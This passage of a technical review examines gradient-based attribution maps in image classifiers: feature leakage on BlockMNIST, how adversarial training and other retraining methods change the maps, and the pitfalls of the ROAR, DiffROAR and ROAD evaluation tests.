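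The theorem also shows that the gradient is zero on blocks that never hold the signal, so the map does separate places that are sometimes informative from places that never are. This separation reflects the whole dataset, not any one image. A margin depends on the worst example and ignores frequencies, so in the limit a position that held the signal in one image out of a thousand would be marked as strongly as the most common one.

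It is less certain how much of this applies to BlockMNIST. In the simplified data, the two classes are exact opposites, so adding up the blocks is enough to classify them. In BlockMNIST, a 0 is not the negative of a 1, and a ResNet18 has many layers in which to treat them differently. The theorem shows that the preference for large margins alone can cause leakage, without any defect in the training, but it does not establish that BlockMNIST networks compute a sum.

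### Averaged features in other data

Research on adversarial robustness provides evidence that the pattern is more general. A network is adversarially robust if it keeps its prediction when someone alters the input slightly to cause an error. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers data in k clusters, where each example is its cluster's centre plus random noise. The centres are at right angles to one another and equally long. Some clusters belong to the positive class and the others to the negative class, and the training labels give only the class.

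Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent makes every positive neuron's weights approximately proportional to the sum of all the positive centres, and likewise for the negative neurons and centres. The trained network is almost perfectly accurate, but a network with one neuron for each cluster could withstand alterations about √k times larger than those that make the trained network misclassify inputs. The proof covers a finite number of gradient descent steps, so it does not need Theorem 1's assumption of convergence. It does require that the output weights are fixed, the initial weights are tiny, and the number of input dimensions grows at least as fast as k¹⁰.

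The averaging does not seem to need such extreme conditions. In a synthetic test with k = 10 clusters (so k¹⁰ is ten billion), 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, each neuron's weights pointed about equally towards all five centres of its own class.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, after merging the classes into two groups of five. The evidence here is less direct. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network and trained only those two layers. The "features" were the average internal activations for each of the ten classes, so the averaging was over activations, not pixels. On MNIST, they trained networks from scratch to tell odd digits from even ones but did not examine the weights. Networks trained with all ten digit labels withstood attacks better,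 which fits the theory but could have other causes.

The theorem has a consequence for attribution maps, although none of these experiments involved them. At an input from one positive cluster, the gradient of an averaging network contains the centres of all the positive clusters in equal amounts. If the clusters were versions of an object in different places, that would be feature leakage. The two theorems cover different data, with every positive example in the block data having an exact opposite in the negative class, while the cluster centres here are all at right angles to each other. Similar solutions appear in both cases, so the result of Shah and colleagues is less likely to depend on a quirk of their design.

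Li and colleagues also tried a remedy, training the network to predict the cluster instead of the class. Each neuron's weights then aligned with a single centre, both in their proof and in their tests on synthetic data and CIFAR-10. They also construct an averaging network that predicts every cluster correctly, so the labels alone do not guarantee this alignment, but gradient descent does not lead to that network. A standard network might therefore produce much cleaner maps on BlockMNIST if it were trained with four labels that record the digit and its position, though neither paper reports trying this.

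The ten-number example shows how robustness is linked to gradient maps. To change the classifier's answer by altering only the signal, an attacker must lower it from 1 to below 0. Lowering all five possible places together takes a change of only a little over 0.2 in each. The gradient marks these same five places, and a network that has to withstand such small changes to them cannot simply add the five numbers.

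## Retrained networks whose gradients do find the signal

Adversarial training makes a network withstand small changes by training it on the most damaging ones. The experimenter first fixes a budget ε for how far an image may move, and a way to measure the movement. Under the ℓ∞ measure, each pixel may change by at most ε. Under the ℓ2 measure, the square root of the summed squared changes may be at most ε, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Each round of training then has five steps:

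1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each image, and move the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the image has now moved further than the budget allows, bring it back to the nearest permitted image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.

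Researchers call steps 2 to 4 projected gradient descent (PGD), although they increase the loss. For networks trained on photographs, Shah and colleagues used eight gradient steps, each one quarter of the budget in size.

Adversarial training affects gradient maps directly because the attack follows the input gradient. With a small ℓ∞ budget ε, an attacker can raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the loss's input gradient. Every pixel with a sizeable gradient adds to that sum, including pixels over an uninformative patch. A network can therefore lower its training loss by becoming less sensitive to the patch, as long as it still recognises the digit.

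### BlockMNIST after adversarial training

On BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues used an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 2 for the ResNet18 and 4 for the MLP. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a budget of 4 can turn 16 of the image's 1,568 pixels from black to white. Both networks matched the standard networks' 99.99% accuracy. Their gradient maps highlight the digit and leave the patch dark in all 40 example images.

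The result also holds for 2 against 4, 3 against 7, and all ten digits. The 3 against 7 experiment used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, so the effect does not depend on measuring changes by the ℓ2 norm.

The five other attribution methods also stop leaking on the robust MLP, where they mark only the digit. On the robust ResNet18, all but LRP stop leaking. LRP still marks the null block, as it did on BlockMNIST-Top, so the fault probably lies in how LRP handles this kind of network.

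Occlusion matters most here because it makes a large change to a block of 28 by 28 pixels. A robust network could in principle have a gradient near zero at the patch and still react strongly to covering part of it. The dark occlusion maps suggest that the robust network also reacts little to these larger changes.

The robust networks must still use the lower half, since they classify images with the digit there just as well. They must respond to a digit in either half but not to small changes to a patch in the same place. The block data with ten numbers, where the signal is +1 or −1 in one of the first five places, show how a network could do this.

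### One pair of neurons per position

The standard network sums the five places, which fails once the budget ε passes 0.2. Shah and colleagues trained their robust network on these data with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, which is too large for the plain sum to work.

They conjecture that training arrives at a network with two neurons for each possible position, one for each sign. Up to a constant factor, its score is the sum of h(xᵢ) over the five places, where

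h(t) = ReLU(3t − 1) − ReLU(−3t − 1).

The function h is zero when t lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and outside that range it rises or falls with slope 3. For the input with +1 in third place, h is 2 in that place and 0 in the four empty places, so the score is positive. The gradient is proportional to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), because the neurons for the empty places stay off under any small change.

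This calculation is essentially the proof of the paper's Lemma 1, which states that for every input, the gradient of this classifier is nonzero only at the signal's position. The paper does not prove that adversarial training leads to this classifier. If training converges and the attack always finds the worst permitted change, the result should be a classifier with the largest possible margin over all the altered inputs. Shah and colleagues could not work out that classifier even for ten numbers, and they conjecture that it is the one above (Conjecture 1).

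The evidence comes from a network with 50,000 hidden neurons. The neurons whose input weights concentrate on a single place have large output weights, and most biases are negative, as a dead zone requires. These findings support the general design but not the exact constants.

The constants in fact cause trouble. The conjecture is meant for an ℓ∞ budget "close to 0.5", and with five possible positions the classifier cannot withstand that much. Suppose the signal is +1 and the attacker lowers all five places by ε. Once ε exceeds 1/3, the four empty places leave the dead zone and begin to count against the true class. The score is then proportional to

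(2 − 3ε) − 4(3ε − 1) = 6 − 15ε,

which reaches zero at ε = 0.4. That is twice what the sum tolerates, but well short of 0.5. A wider dead zone, from −1/2 to 1/2, does better. The table gives each classifier's lowest score for an input of class +1. The three columns use different scales, so only the signs are comparable.

| Change allowed in each number | Sum of five places | Pairs, dead zone to 1/3 | Pairs, dead zone to 1/2 |
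|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 0.1 |

At a budget of 0.45, the conjectured classifier gets some altered inputs wrong while another network of the same design gets them all right. The conjectured classifier therefore doesn't have the largest margin, so the conjecture is false as printed for this budget and five positions. The error looks fixable, because among networks built from such pairs, with every neuron's norm held at 1, the margin is largest when the dead zone extends as far as the budget. A dead zone of 1/3 would suit a budget of 1/3, which is close to the 0.35 in the experiment. Lemma 1 doesn't depend on the exact width, since its argument works for any dead zone that contains 0 and excludes the signal.

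The same arithmetic suggests that a light dose of adversarial training may not be enough. With no attacker, the sum has about four times the margin of separate detectors. As the budget grows, the sum loses its margin faster, but it stays ahead of the paired neurons until ε reaches about 0.17. (Other designs may lie between these two, so the true switch could come elsewhere.)

With a dead zone, the network can still respond to larger changes in an area that is dark on the map. If +1 stays in third place and −1.1 is written in fifth, the conjectured network changes its answer to −1. Its gradient at the original input doesn't show this, because the network no longer responds to the first small step towards a signal in fifth place. On BlockMNIST, the robust map may be easier to read as a picture of the evidence in the image partly because the network is no longer sensitive to small, digit-like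 changes in the patch.

### Robustness away from the signal

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on a particular network. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold. A small change along the surface, such as tilting a digit slightly, keeps the image realistic. Most random changes lead off the surface and look like speckle.

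They call a network off-manifold robust if the part of random noise that points off the surface accounts for only a small fraction of the expected squared change that the noise causes in the output. They prove that, as the noise becomes fainter, this fraction approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. If the gradient is (3, 1) and only the first direction lies along the surface, both fractions are 1/10. The theorem is close to a restatement, but it turns a question about how a gradient map looks into one about how the network responds to noise.

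For heat maps, the relevant surface is narrower than the set of realistic images. Srinivas and colleagues split each image into a signal, which lies inside a mask, and a distractor, which lies outside it. The mask must be the smallest one that leaves the distractor statistically independent of the label. In pictures of cats and dogs whose backgrounds carry no information about the animal, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Some datasets have no distractor. For example, if one class consists of photographs of deep space, the background is informative too.

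They then argue that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely on the signal. The gradient of its log-probability for a class combines the gradients of every class's log-density. The distractor contributes equally to each of these, so its contributions cancel.

That cancellation is less secure when the signal moves. Add faint Gaussian noise of size σ to the ten numbers, and the best classifier's log-odds for class +1 are

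log Σ exp(xᵢ/σ²) − log Σ exp(−xᵢ/σ²),

with both sums running over the five possible places. For the input with +1 in third place, the gradient over those places is then almost exactly proportional to (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1/4, 1/4). The nearest inputs of the other class have −1 in one of the empty places, at a distance of √2, whereas turning the signal itself from +1 to −1 means travelling a distance of 2. So the ideal classifier leaks as well, though much less than the sum. In BlockMNIST, the nearest image of the other class probably has its digit in the same half, and there the cancellation may work nearly as claimed.

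Ordinary robust training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should favour the signal. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss counteracts this penalty only where sensitivity is useful, because becoming less sensitive to realistic changes makes the classifier worse, while becoming less sensitive to speckle does not. They acknowledge that this explanation isn't rigorous, and their main support is experimental.

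For CIFAR-10, an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, was used to estimate 128 directions of realistic change at each image. As the robust training of a ResNet18 was strengthened, its response to unrealistic changes fell while its response to realistic ones stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, both responses fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients resembled image structure most closely at intermediate training strengths, and excessively robust networks lost that resemblance.

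Their test with a letter "A" beside an MNIST digit is the most similar to BlockMNIST. The standard ResNet18 already responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training greatly strengthened this tendency. The standard network's tendency fits poorly with the equal weights of the ten-number theorem, which is a reason not to treat the theorem as a full description of networks trained on images.

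### Other ways to change the network

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* proposes a penalty in place of an attack. If a network's logits are f₁ to f_C, one can read the quantity

log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_C)

as the logarithm of how probable the network considers the image, whatever its class, up to a constant. The method adds the length of this quantity's input gradient to the training loss, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's strength. The hope is that features with an erratic effect on the logits will have large gradients here, so that the penalty discourages the network from using them.

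Yang and colleagues repair a trained network with the weight edit described earlier, which makes an image with the patch produce the features of a cleaned copy. The change to a layer is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row of numbers, and they choose the row so that the edit affects the network's handling of other images as little as possible. They apply Integrated Gradients along the path between the two images and pick the layer where the attributions align best with a possible edit. They repeat this until the network's outputs for the two images are close enough or its accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

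Both papers use the leakage score described earlier, which measures Integrated Gradients attributions in the null block. The first five rows of the table come from the density-smoothing experiments, and the last four from the repair experiments.

| Network | Leakage score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 3.324 | 99.02% |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 2.313 | 98.97% |
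| Penalty on the gradient of one logit | 3.461 | 94.56% |
| Density smoothing | 2.259 | 93.05% |
| Standard | 3.597 | 99.17% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned images | 2.929 | 98.67% |
| One cleaned image, last layer edited | 2.655 | 98.97% |
| One cleaned image, layer chosen by attribution | 2.417 | 99.03% |

None of these methods brings the score near zero. PGD lowers it by 37%, density smoothing by 38% and the best repair by 33%. The drop from PGD is smaller than the clean maps of Shah and colleagues would suggest. Different budgets could explain some of the gap. A patch can also look dark next to a very bright digit and still have a sizeable score.

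PGD seems to offer the better tradeoff in this comparison. Density smoothing has about 2% less leakage, but its accuracy is almost six percentage points lower. PGD also keeps more accuracy under an ℓ2 attack (92.75% against 85.41%), while density smoothing is slightly ahead under an ℓ∞ attack (29.36% against 28.05%).

The one-step attack and the one-logit penalty are more informative about causes. They raise accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 73.57% to 87.48% and 83.46% respectively, but barely reduce leakage. The paper concludes that adversarial robustness is not sufficient to suppress leakage, which seems right if robustness means resisting one particular attack to some degree. It attributes PGD's advantage to repeated steps from a random starting point. The repeated steps are probably the important part, because Shah and colleagues left out the random start when training on photographs.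 If they also left it out on BlockMNIST, their maps were clean without it.

A network could satisfy the density penalty completely without changing any of its predictions. As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, adding the same function to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so subtracting the penalised quantity from each logit would make that quantity zero for every image at no loss of accuracy. The leakage score is also computed from the logits, so this shift alone could change it too. The lost accuracy shows that the real network did change its predictions, but the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from shifting the logits.

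Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, change the network and produce the map in the same procedure. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning, starts with a copy of the trained network and a mask for every training image that initially keeps all of it. It then alternates between two tasks:

- It shrinks each mask as far as it can while the copy's output on the masked image stays close to its output on the full one, and rounds the mask so that each part is either kept or erased.
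- It retrains the copy to give the same output with and without the erased parts, and to agree with the original network on full images.

Erased parts take on a uniform colour near the dataset average. By the end, the copy has learned to tolerate this erasure, so removing the background no longer disrupts its predictions merely because the image looks unusual. The final mask is the attribution map.

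Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on digits placed among smaller decoy digits, and on chest X-rays where they had added a faint patch of noise to every healthy case. To score a map, they took its top-ranked pixels, as many as the true signal contains, and divided the number of pixels shared with the signal by the number in either set, so a perfect map scores 1.

| Map | Digits among decoys | X-rays with a noise patch |
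|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| FullGrad, a variant that adds gradients from inner layers | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Distractor Erasure Tuning | 0.461 | 0.821 |

These improvements are large, but they provide little evidence about gradients, because the method's maps are learned masks and the experiments do not include BlockMNIST. The masks are also coarser than single pixels, which helps when the true signal is one compact region. Using the method requires the original network and its full training data.

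### Whose map it is

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies widely. On BlockMNIST, accuracy did not measurably fall in one study and fell by 0.15 percentage points in the other. On photographs, Shah and colleagues found that the robust networks were less accurate on all four of their benchmarks. BlockMNIST is an easy task with two very different digits, so the small loss there is a poor guide to harder tasks.

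A less visible drawback of retraining is that the clean gradient map describes a different network. The standard and robust ResNet18 classify almost every BlockMNIST test image alike, yet their gradient maps differ at the patch. The robust network's map shows that the task can be solved without local sensitivity to the patch, but the standard network is locally sensitive to it.

Bhalla and colleagues try to limit this problem by training the copy to imitate the original. The copy gives the same answer as the original on 99.6% of the digit images and on all the X-rays. But two networks can agree on every image while using different features. In the *AttributionLab* dataset, for example, each image contains two informative objects, so one network could use the central objects and another the edge objects. The theorem behind Distractor Erasure Tuning excludes such cases by assuming that the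 signal contains no redundancy.

Their experiments also show that a network's gradients are only loosely connected to its answers. Following an earlier attack on explanations, they trained networks with an extra loss term that pushed the input gradient towards an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner. Classification accuracy stayed the same, but the gradient-based maps became much worse. If training can move a map into a corner without reducing accuracy, a cleaner map after retraining does not show what the network was doing before.

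The X-ray data suggest how this could mislead someone in practice. The original network relied entirely on the faint noise patch. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when Bhalla and colleagues moved the patch to the pneumonia cases. Suppose a hospital retrained that network adversarially, with a budget large enough to erase or imitate the patch. The patch would become unreliable during training, so the new network would have to find another cue, perhaps in the lungs. Its gradient map could then be dark over the patch, which would be correct for the new network. But if the hospital kept using the original network because it was more accurate, that network would still be diagnosing patients from the patch.

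## Photographs, where the informative pixels are unknown: the DiffROAR test

Shah and colleagues also tested gradient maps on photographs, which have no planted feature to show what the right map would look like. They therefore compared how much a newly trained network could learn from the pixels each map ranks highest and from those it ranks lowest.

### Remove and retrain

The method builds on ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to fix the older test of deleting high-ranked pixels. Deleting pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on, which can sharply lower its accuracy even when the pixels are chosen at random. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, a trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell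 from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original network could not use it.

ROAR therefore ranks the pixels of every training and test image by some attribution method, replaces the top t% with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images before measuring its accuracy on the damaged test images. The faster accuracy falls as t grows, the better the method scores. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods this way on three collections of photographs, with five training runs for each setting.

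Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking at every t on all three collections. They did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the network. Two methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of many noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients.

In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues report that plain gradients did slightly better than random when squared before ranking. This complicates the below-random result, which people often cite as proof that gradients are no better than chance. Squaring can change a ranking only if the original took account of signs, so the below-random result seems to concern signed gradients, with large negative values ranked at the bottom. Assumption (A) is about gradient magnitudes, and ranking by those did slightly better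 than chance.

### Keeping the top and keeping the bottom

Shah and colleagues wanted a direct comparison between high-ranked and low-ranked pixels, since that is what (A) is about. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the values in each image by gradient magnitude, counting every colour channel separately.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of each image and sets the rest to zero, and another that keeps only the bottom k%.
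3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's, and average over five runs.

In symbols,

DiffROAR(k) = PredPower(top k%) − PredPower(bottom k%),

where PredPower is the best accuracy that any network of that architecture could reach on the masked images. The trained networks in step 3 only estimate it.

Suppose an image has ten pixels. One is +1 or −1 depending on the label, and the other nine are noise. The informative pixel is in the top 20% if the map always ranks it second, and in the bottom 20% if the map always ranks it ninth.

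| Rank of the informative pixel | k = 20% | k = 50% | k = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| 9th | 50 − 100 = −50 | 50 − 100 = −50 | 100 − 100 = 0 |

A positive value is consistent with (A), a negative value contradicts it, and a random ranking gives zero on average. Above k = 50% the two sets overlap, so the value for every map approaches zero, and only results at smaller k are very informative.

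ROAR is closer to a measure of the predictive power of the bottom-ranked pixels, although Shah and colleagues describe it as measuring that of the top-ranked ones. Removing the top 80% leaves the bottom 20%, so ROAR already supplies the second term of DiffROAR, apart from the choice of filler colour. DiffROAR adds the first term, which Hooker and colleagues had tried on its own under the name "keep and retrain". They found that it hardly separated one method from another.

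### Four datasets, three outcomes

Shah and colleagues used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MLP | positive for all k below 100% | positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
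| Fashion-MNIST | MLP | no better than random at most k | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | negative below about k = 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | negative below about k = 40% | positive |

Standard gradients pass at every level on SVHN, so the paper's closing claim of strong evidence that standard models do not satisfy (A) is too broad for this table. The abstract's "may grossly violate" fits the results better.

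The two failures are also not as uniform as they look. At k = 20%, Shah and colleagues give these approximate scores for three other convolutional architectures:

| Architecture | Standard | Adversarially trained (ℓ∞ budget 6/255) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | −5% | 15% |
| InceptionV3 | 2% | 15% |
| VGG11 | 1% | 15% |

Only DenseNet121 scores clearly below zero. The gradient rankings from the other two look more random than inverted. But the gap between standard and robust networks appears across all the architectures and datasets, and it widens as the training budget grows.

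It isn't clear why SVHN should differ. In the main experiment, every MLP was trained on SVHN or Fashion-MNIST and every ResNet on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-10, so the effect of the data is confounded with that of the architecture. If feature leakage were the explanation, maps should be better where the object is always in the same place. That fits SVHN, whose crops are centred on the digit, but not Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes are also centred and the gradients did no better than chance. Leakage may still affect gradients on photographs, but DiffROAR was not designed to detect it.

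### The checks

The main results held under several changes to the procedure. When gradients of the loss replaced gradients of the logit, standard ResNets still scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, this time for k below about 30%. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or momentum of the retrained networks did not change the pattern on CIFAR-10, and neither did filling the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros.

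The results for signed gradients are less clear. Shah and colleagues multiplied each gradient entry by the sign of the input value and ranked the results. For standard MLPs on Fashion-MNIST, this was again no better than random. For a standard ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it did better than magnitudes when k was below 50%, though robust networks did better still. In the introduction to their appendix, they state that signed gradients fail (A) for both standard and robust models. This contradicts their results section, which includes a plot and reports a positive score for robust MLPs at every k below 100%.

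Without retraining, the results depend on the kind of network. Standard ResNets still fail and robust ones still pass, but standard MLPs pass too. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the networks being unfamiliar with masked images, so they keep the retraining. Retraining has a drawback, but it is a reasonable choice given the drop to 0.5% that Hooker and colleagues found.

### What a new network can learn

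(A) is about the original network, but DiffROAR measures both accuracies on newly trained networks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that if removing pixels lowers accuracy, those pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines for attribution methods, is more critical, saying that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, not of a particular model.

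The two-object images of *AttributionLab* show how much the informative features can differ from the ones a network uses. The network used the object at the edge and ignored the central one, which was just as informative, so a correct map would rank the edge object highest. A new network trained on only the top pixels can classify perfectly, but so can one trained on a bottom set that includes the central object. The correct map therefore scores zero, the same as a random one. A map that wrongly ranked both objects above the background would score 50 points, because it would leave nothing useful at the bottom. When features are redundant, a map scores higher for marking everything informative, whether or not the network used it.

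Photographs are highly redundant, as the 63.53% accuracy from a random tenth of the pixels shows. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, using Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop to choose which pixels to remove, and found that accuracy held up until 70% were gone. These methods might have picked useless pixels, or useful ones whose information was repeated elsewhere in the image. Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sharp fall in accuracy as t rises, which would show that the last copy of the information had just been removed. That fall would still not show which copy the original network relied on.

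Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the major limitation of both tests is that they depend on retrained models learning the same features as the original. They cite findings that separate runs of one architecture learn similar things. Those findings seem to give little support here, because a network whose training images lack the pixels the original relied on most has to learn something else.

The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR contain an even clearer example, although they did not present it that way. Each data point has 16 numbers. Only four carry a weak signal about the label, and all 16 share a strong noise term. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative numbers first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the numbers were gone and the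 informative ones began to be removed. They count this as a success for retraining because the ranking was wrong.

But those 12 numbers are suppressor variables. They carry the shared noise without the signal, so the fitted model can use them to subtract the noise from the other four, and a least-squares fit will almost always give them weight for that purpose. Removing them damages that model, so the quick fall was at least partly a correct measurement of its dependence on them. The retrained model manages without them because it can cancel much of the noise by combining the four informative numbers. ROAR was therefore right about the data here but wrong about the fitted model, which is what (A) is about.

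### The shape of the mask

Retraining causes another difficulty, because the new network sees more than the surviving pixels. It also sees where the holes are.

For a linear classifier with ten classes, the gradient for the predicted class is just that class's weights, so every image with the same prediction gets the same mask. A new network could learn to recognise the ten masks and recover the original classifier's prediction even if no informative pixels remained. A deep network's masks vary more among images with the same prediction, but the pixel ranking still depends on the predicted class, so the masks could reveal some information about it. In ROAR, this would make a good map look bad, because accuracy would stay high after the informative pixels were removed. In DiffROAR, it would raise both accuracies and might increase or decrease the difference between them.

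Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed a variant, ROAD (remove and debias), to reduce it, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023). ROAD replaces the fixed filler with values meant to keep the image close to the normal distribution of images, which should make the holes harder to see. The noise-filled version of DiffROAR is a similar check. Its result did not change, which suggests that the outline of zeros was not producing the scores, but the check is weak because speckled noise is also easy to spot in a smooth photograph.

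Song and colleagues found a separate problem that remains even if the outline says nothing about the label. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, they compared removing random single pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

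Neither procedure uses any information about the network, yet ROAR would score the rectangle as a far better explanation, because a network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels but cannot reconstruct a bird that is missing entirely.

This suggests that simply blurring a map, so that its top pixels clump together, can improve its score. Song and colleagues blurred nine maps with two standard filters, on three datasets and at three levels of removal. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with the other. Under ROAD the counts were 76 and 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported that one of its own maps matched the best-performing ones after smoothing. Before blurring, the raggedness of the masks alone accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy between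 methods.

They argue that this matters because of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a filter that sees only the map can't add information about the network that produced it. They also construct a case where processing destroys all such information and still improves the score. Each input has two features, the first equal to the label and the second irrelevant. The map marks the first feature for some models and the second for others, so deleting the marked feature sometimes leaves the label intact. If every map is replaced with one that always marks the first feature, deletion always removes the label and the score is as good as it can be, although the map no longer depends on the model.

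Some gains from blurring may still be real. A smoothed estimate contains no more information than a noisy one, but it may well be closer to the truth, which was the idea behind SmoothGrad. Song and colleagues conclude only that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence of a more informative map, and they recommend reporting how ragged the masks are alongside the score. This check is especially important for the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image.

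DiffROAR is partly protected because its two masks come from the same map and cover the same area. But the protection fails if the top pixels are clumped and the bottom ones scattered. Scattered pixels give a new network a rough view of the whole picture, so a map that correctly concentrated on one part of the object could get a negative score. This may explain some of the negative values for standard ResNets. It is unlikely to explain all of them, since robust networks, whose top pixels visibly mark a monkey's face or the shape of a fruit, score well on the same photographs.

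### Leaving the network alone

Recent work has mostly returned to testing the original network without retraining. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much such tests depend on the filler. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together, to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They ranked the patches with each of seven attribution methods and removed them in steps of 5%, highest-ranked first. A method scores well if the network's confidence falls quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve.

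They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, painting them with the darkest value in the scan, or masking the attention, which drops a patch from the network's computation altogether. Some of the areas were as follows, with lower values better:

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
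| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

(All three named methods combine gradients with the network's internal activations or attention. Poolpol and colleagues did not test plain input gradients.)

They stress that the ranking of methods changes with the filler. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, whose scores are nearly equal and whose confidence intervals overlap in every column. The comparison with randomly chosen patches gives much stronger evidence, since HiResCAM looks worthless when the patches are painted black but clearly useful when the attention mask removes them. Painting any patches black sharply lowers the network's confidence, so the choice of patches hardly matters.

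Attention masking avoids both the strange colours and the new network, so it is attractive for studying a particular model. But it needs a transformer, so it would not have worked on the ResNets of Shah and colleagues. The study is also small, with 116 test scans, and its classifier was right on 57% of them. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a map can still describe how a weak classifier makes decisions, but the rankings may not carry over to better classifiers.

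Even with a perfect method of removal, researchers would still have to decide what to measure. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight published criteria in a common form that specifies which input changes to compare, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the responses. (ROAR doesn't fit this form because it alters the model as well as the input.) They proved that three of the criteria can contradict one another about the same model and input.

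Their example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Infidelity measures the error in using a map to predict these drops. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the two top-ranked features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when those two are removed. The last column, which is not theirs, is the score with the top two features kept minus the score with the bottom two kept. This is the fixed-model counterpart of DiffROAR.

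| Map | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Top kept minus bottom kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 | −5 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 | 5 |

A different map scores best on each criterion. The first map gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, but it is the only one with a negative score in the last column. This happens because the features interact, so the first two matter most when all the others are present but contribute almost nothing by themselves. A map can therefore have a negative DiffROAR score and still be right about the effects of single features.

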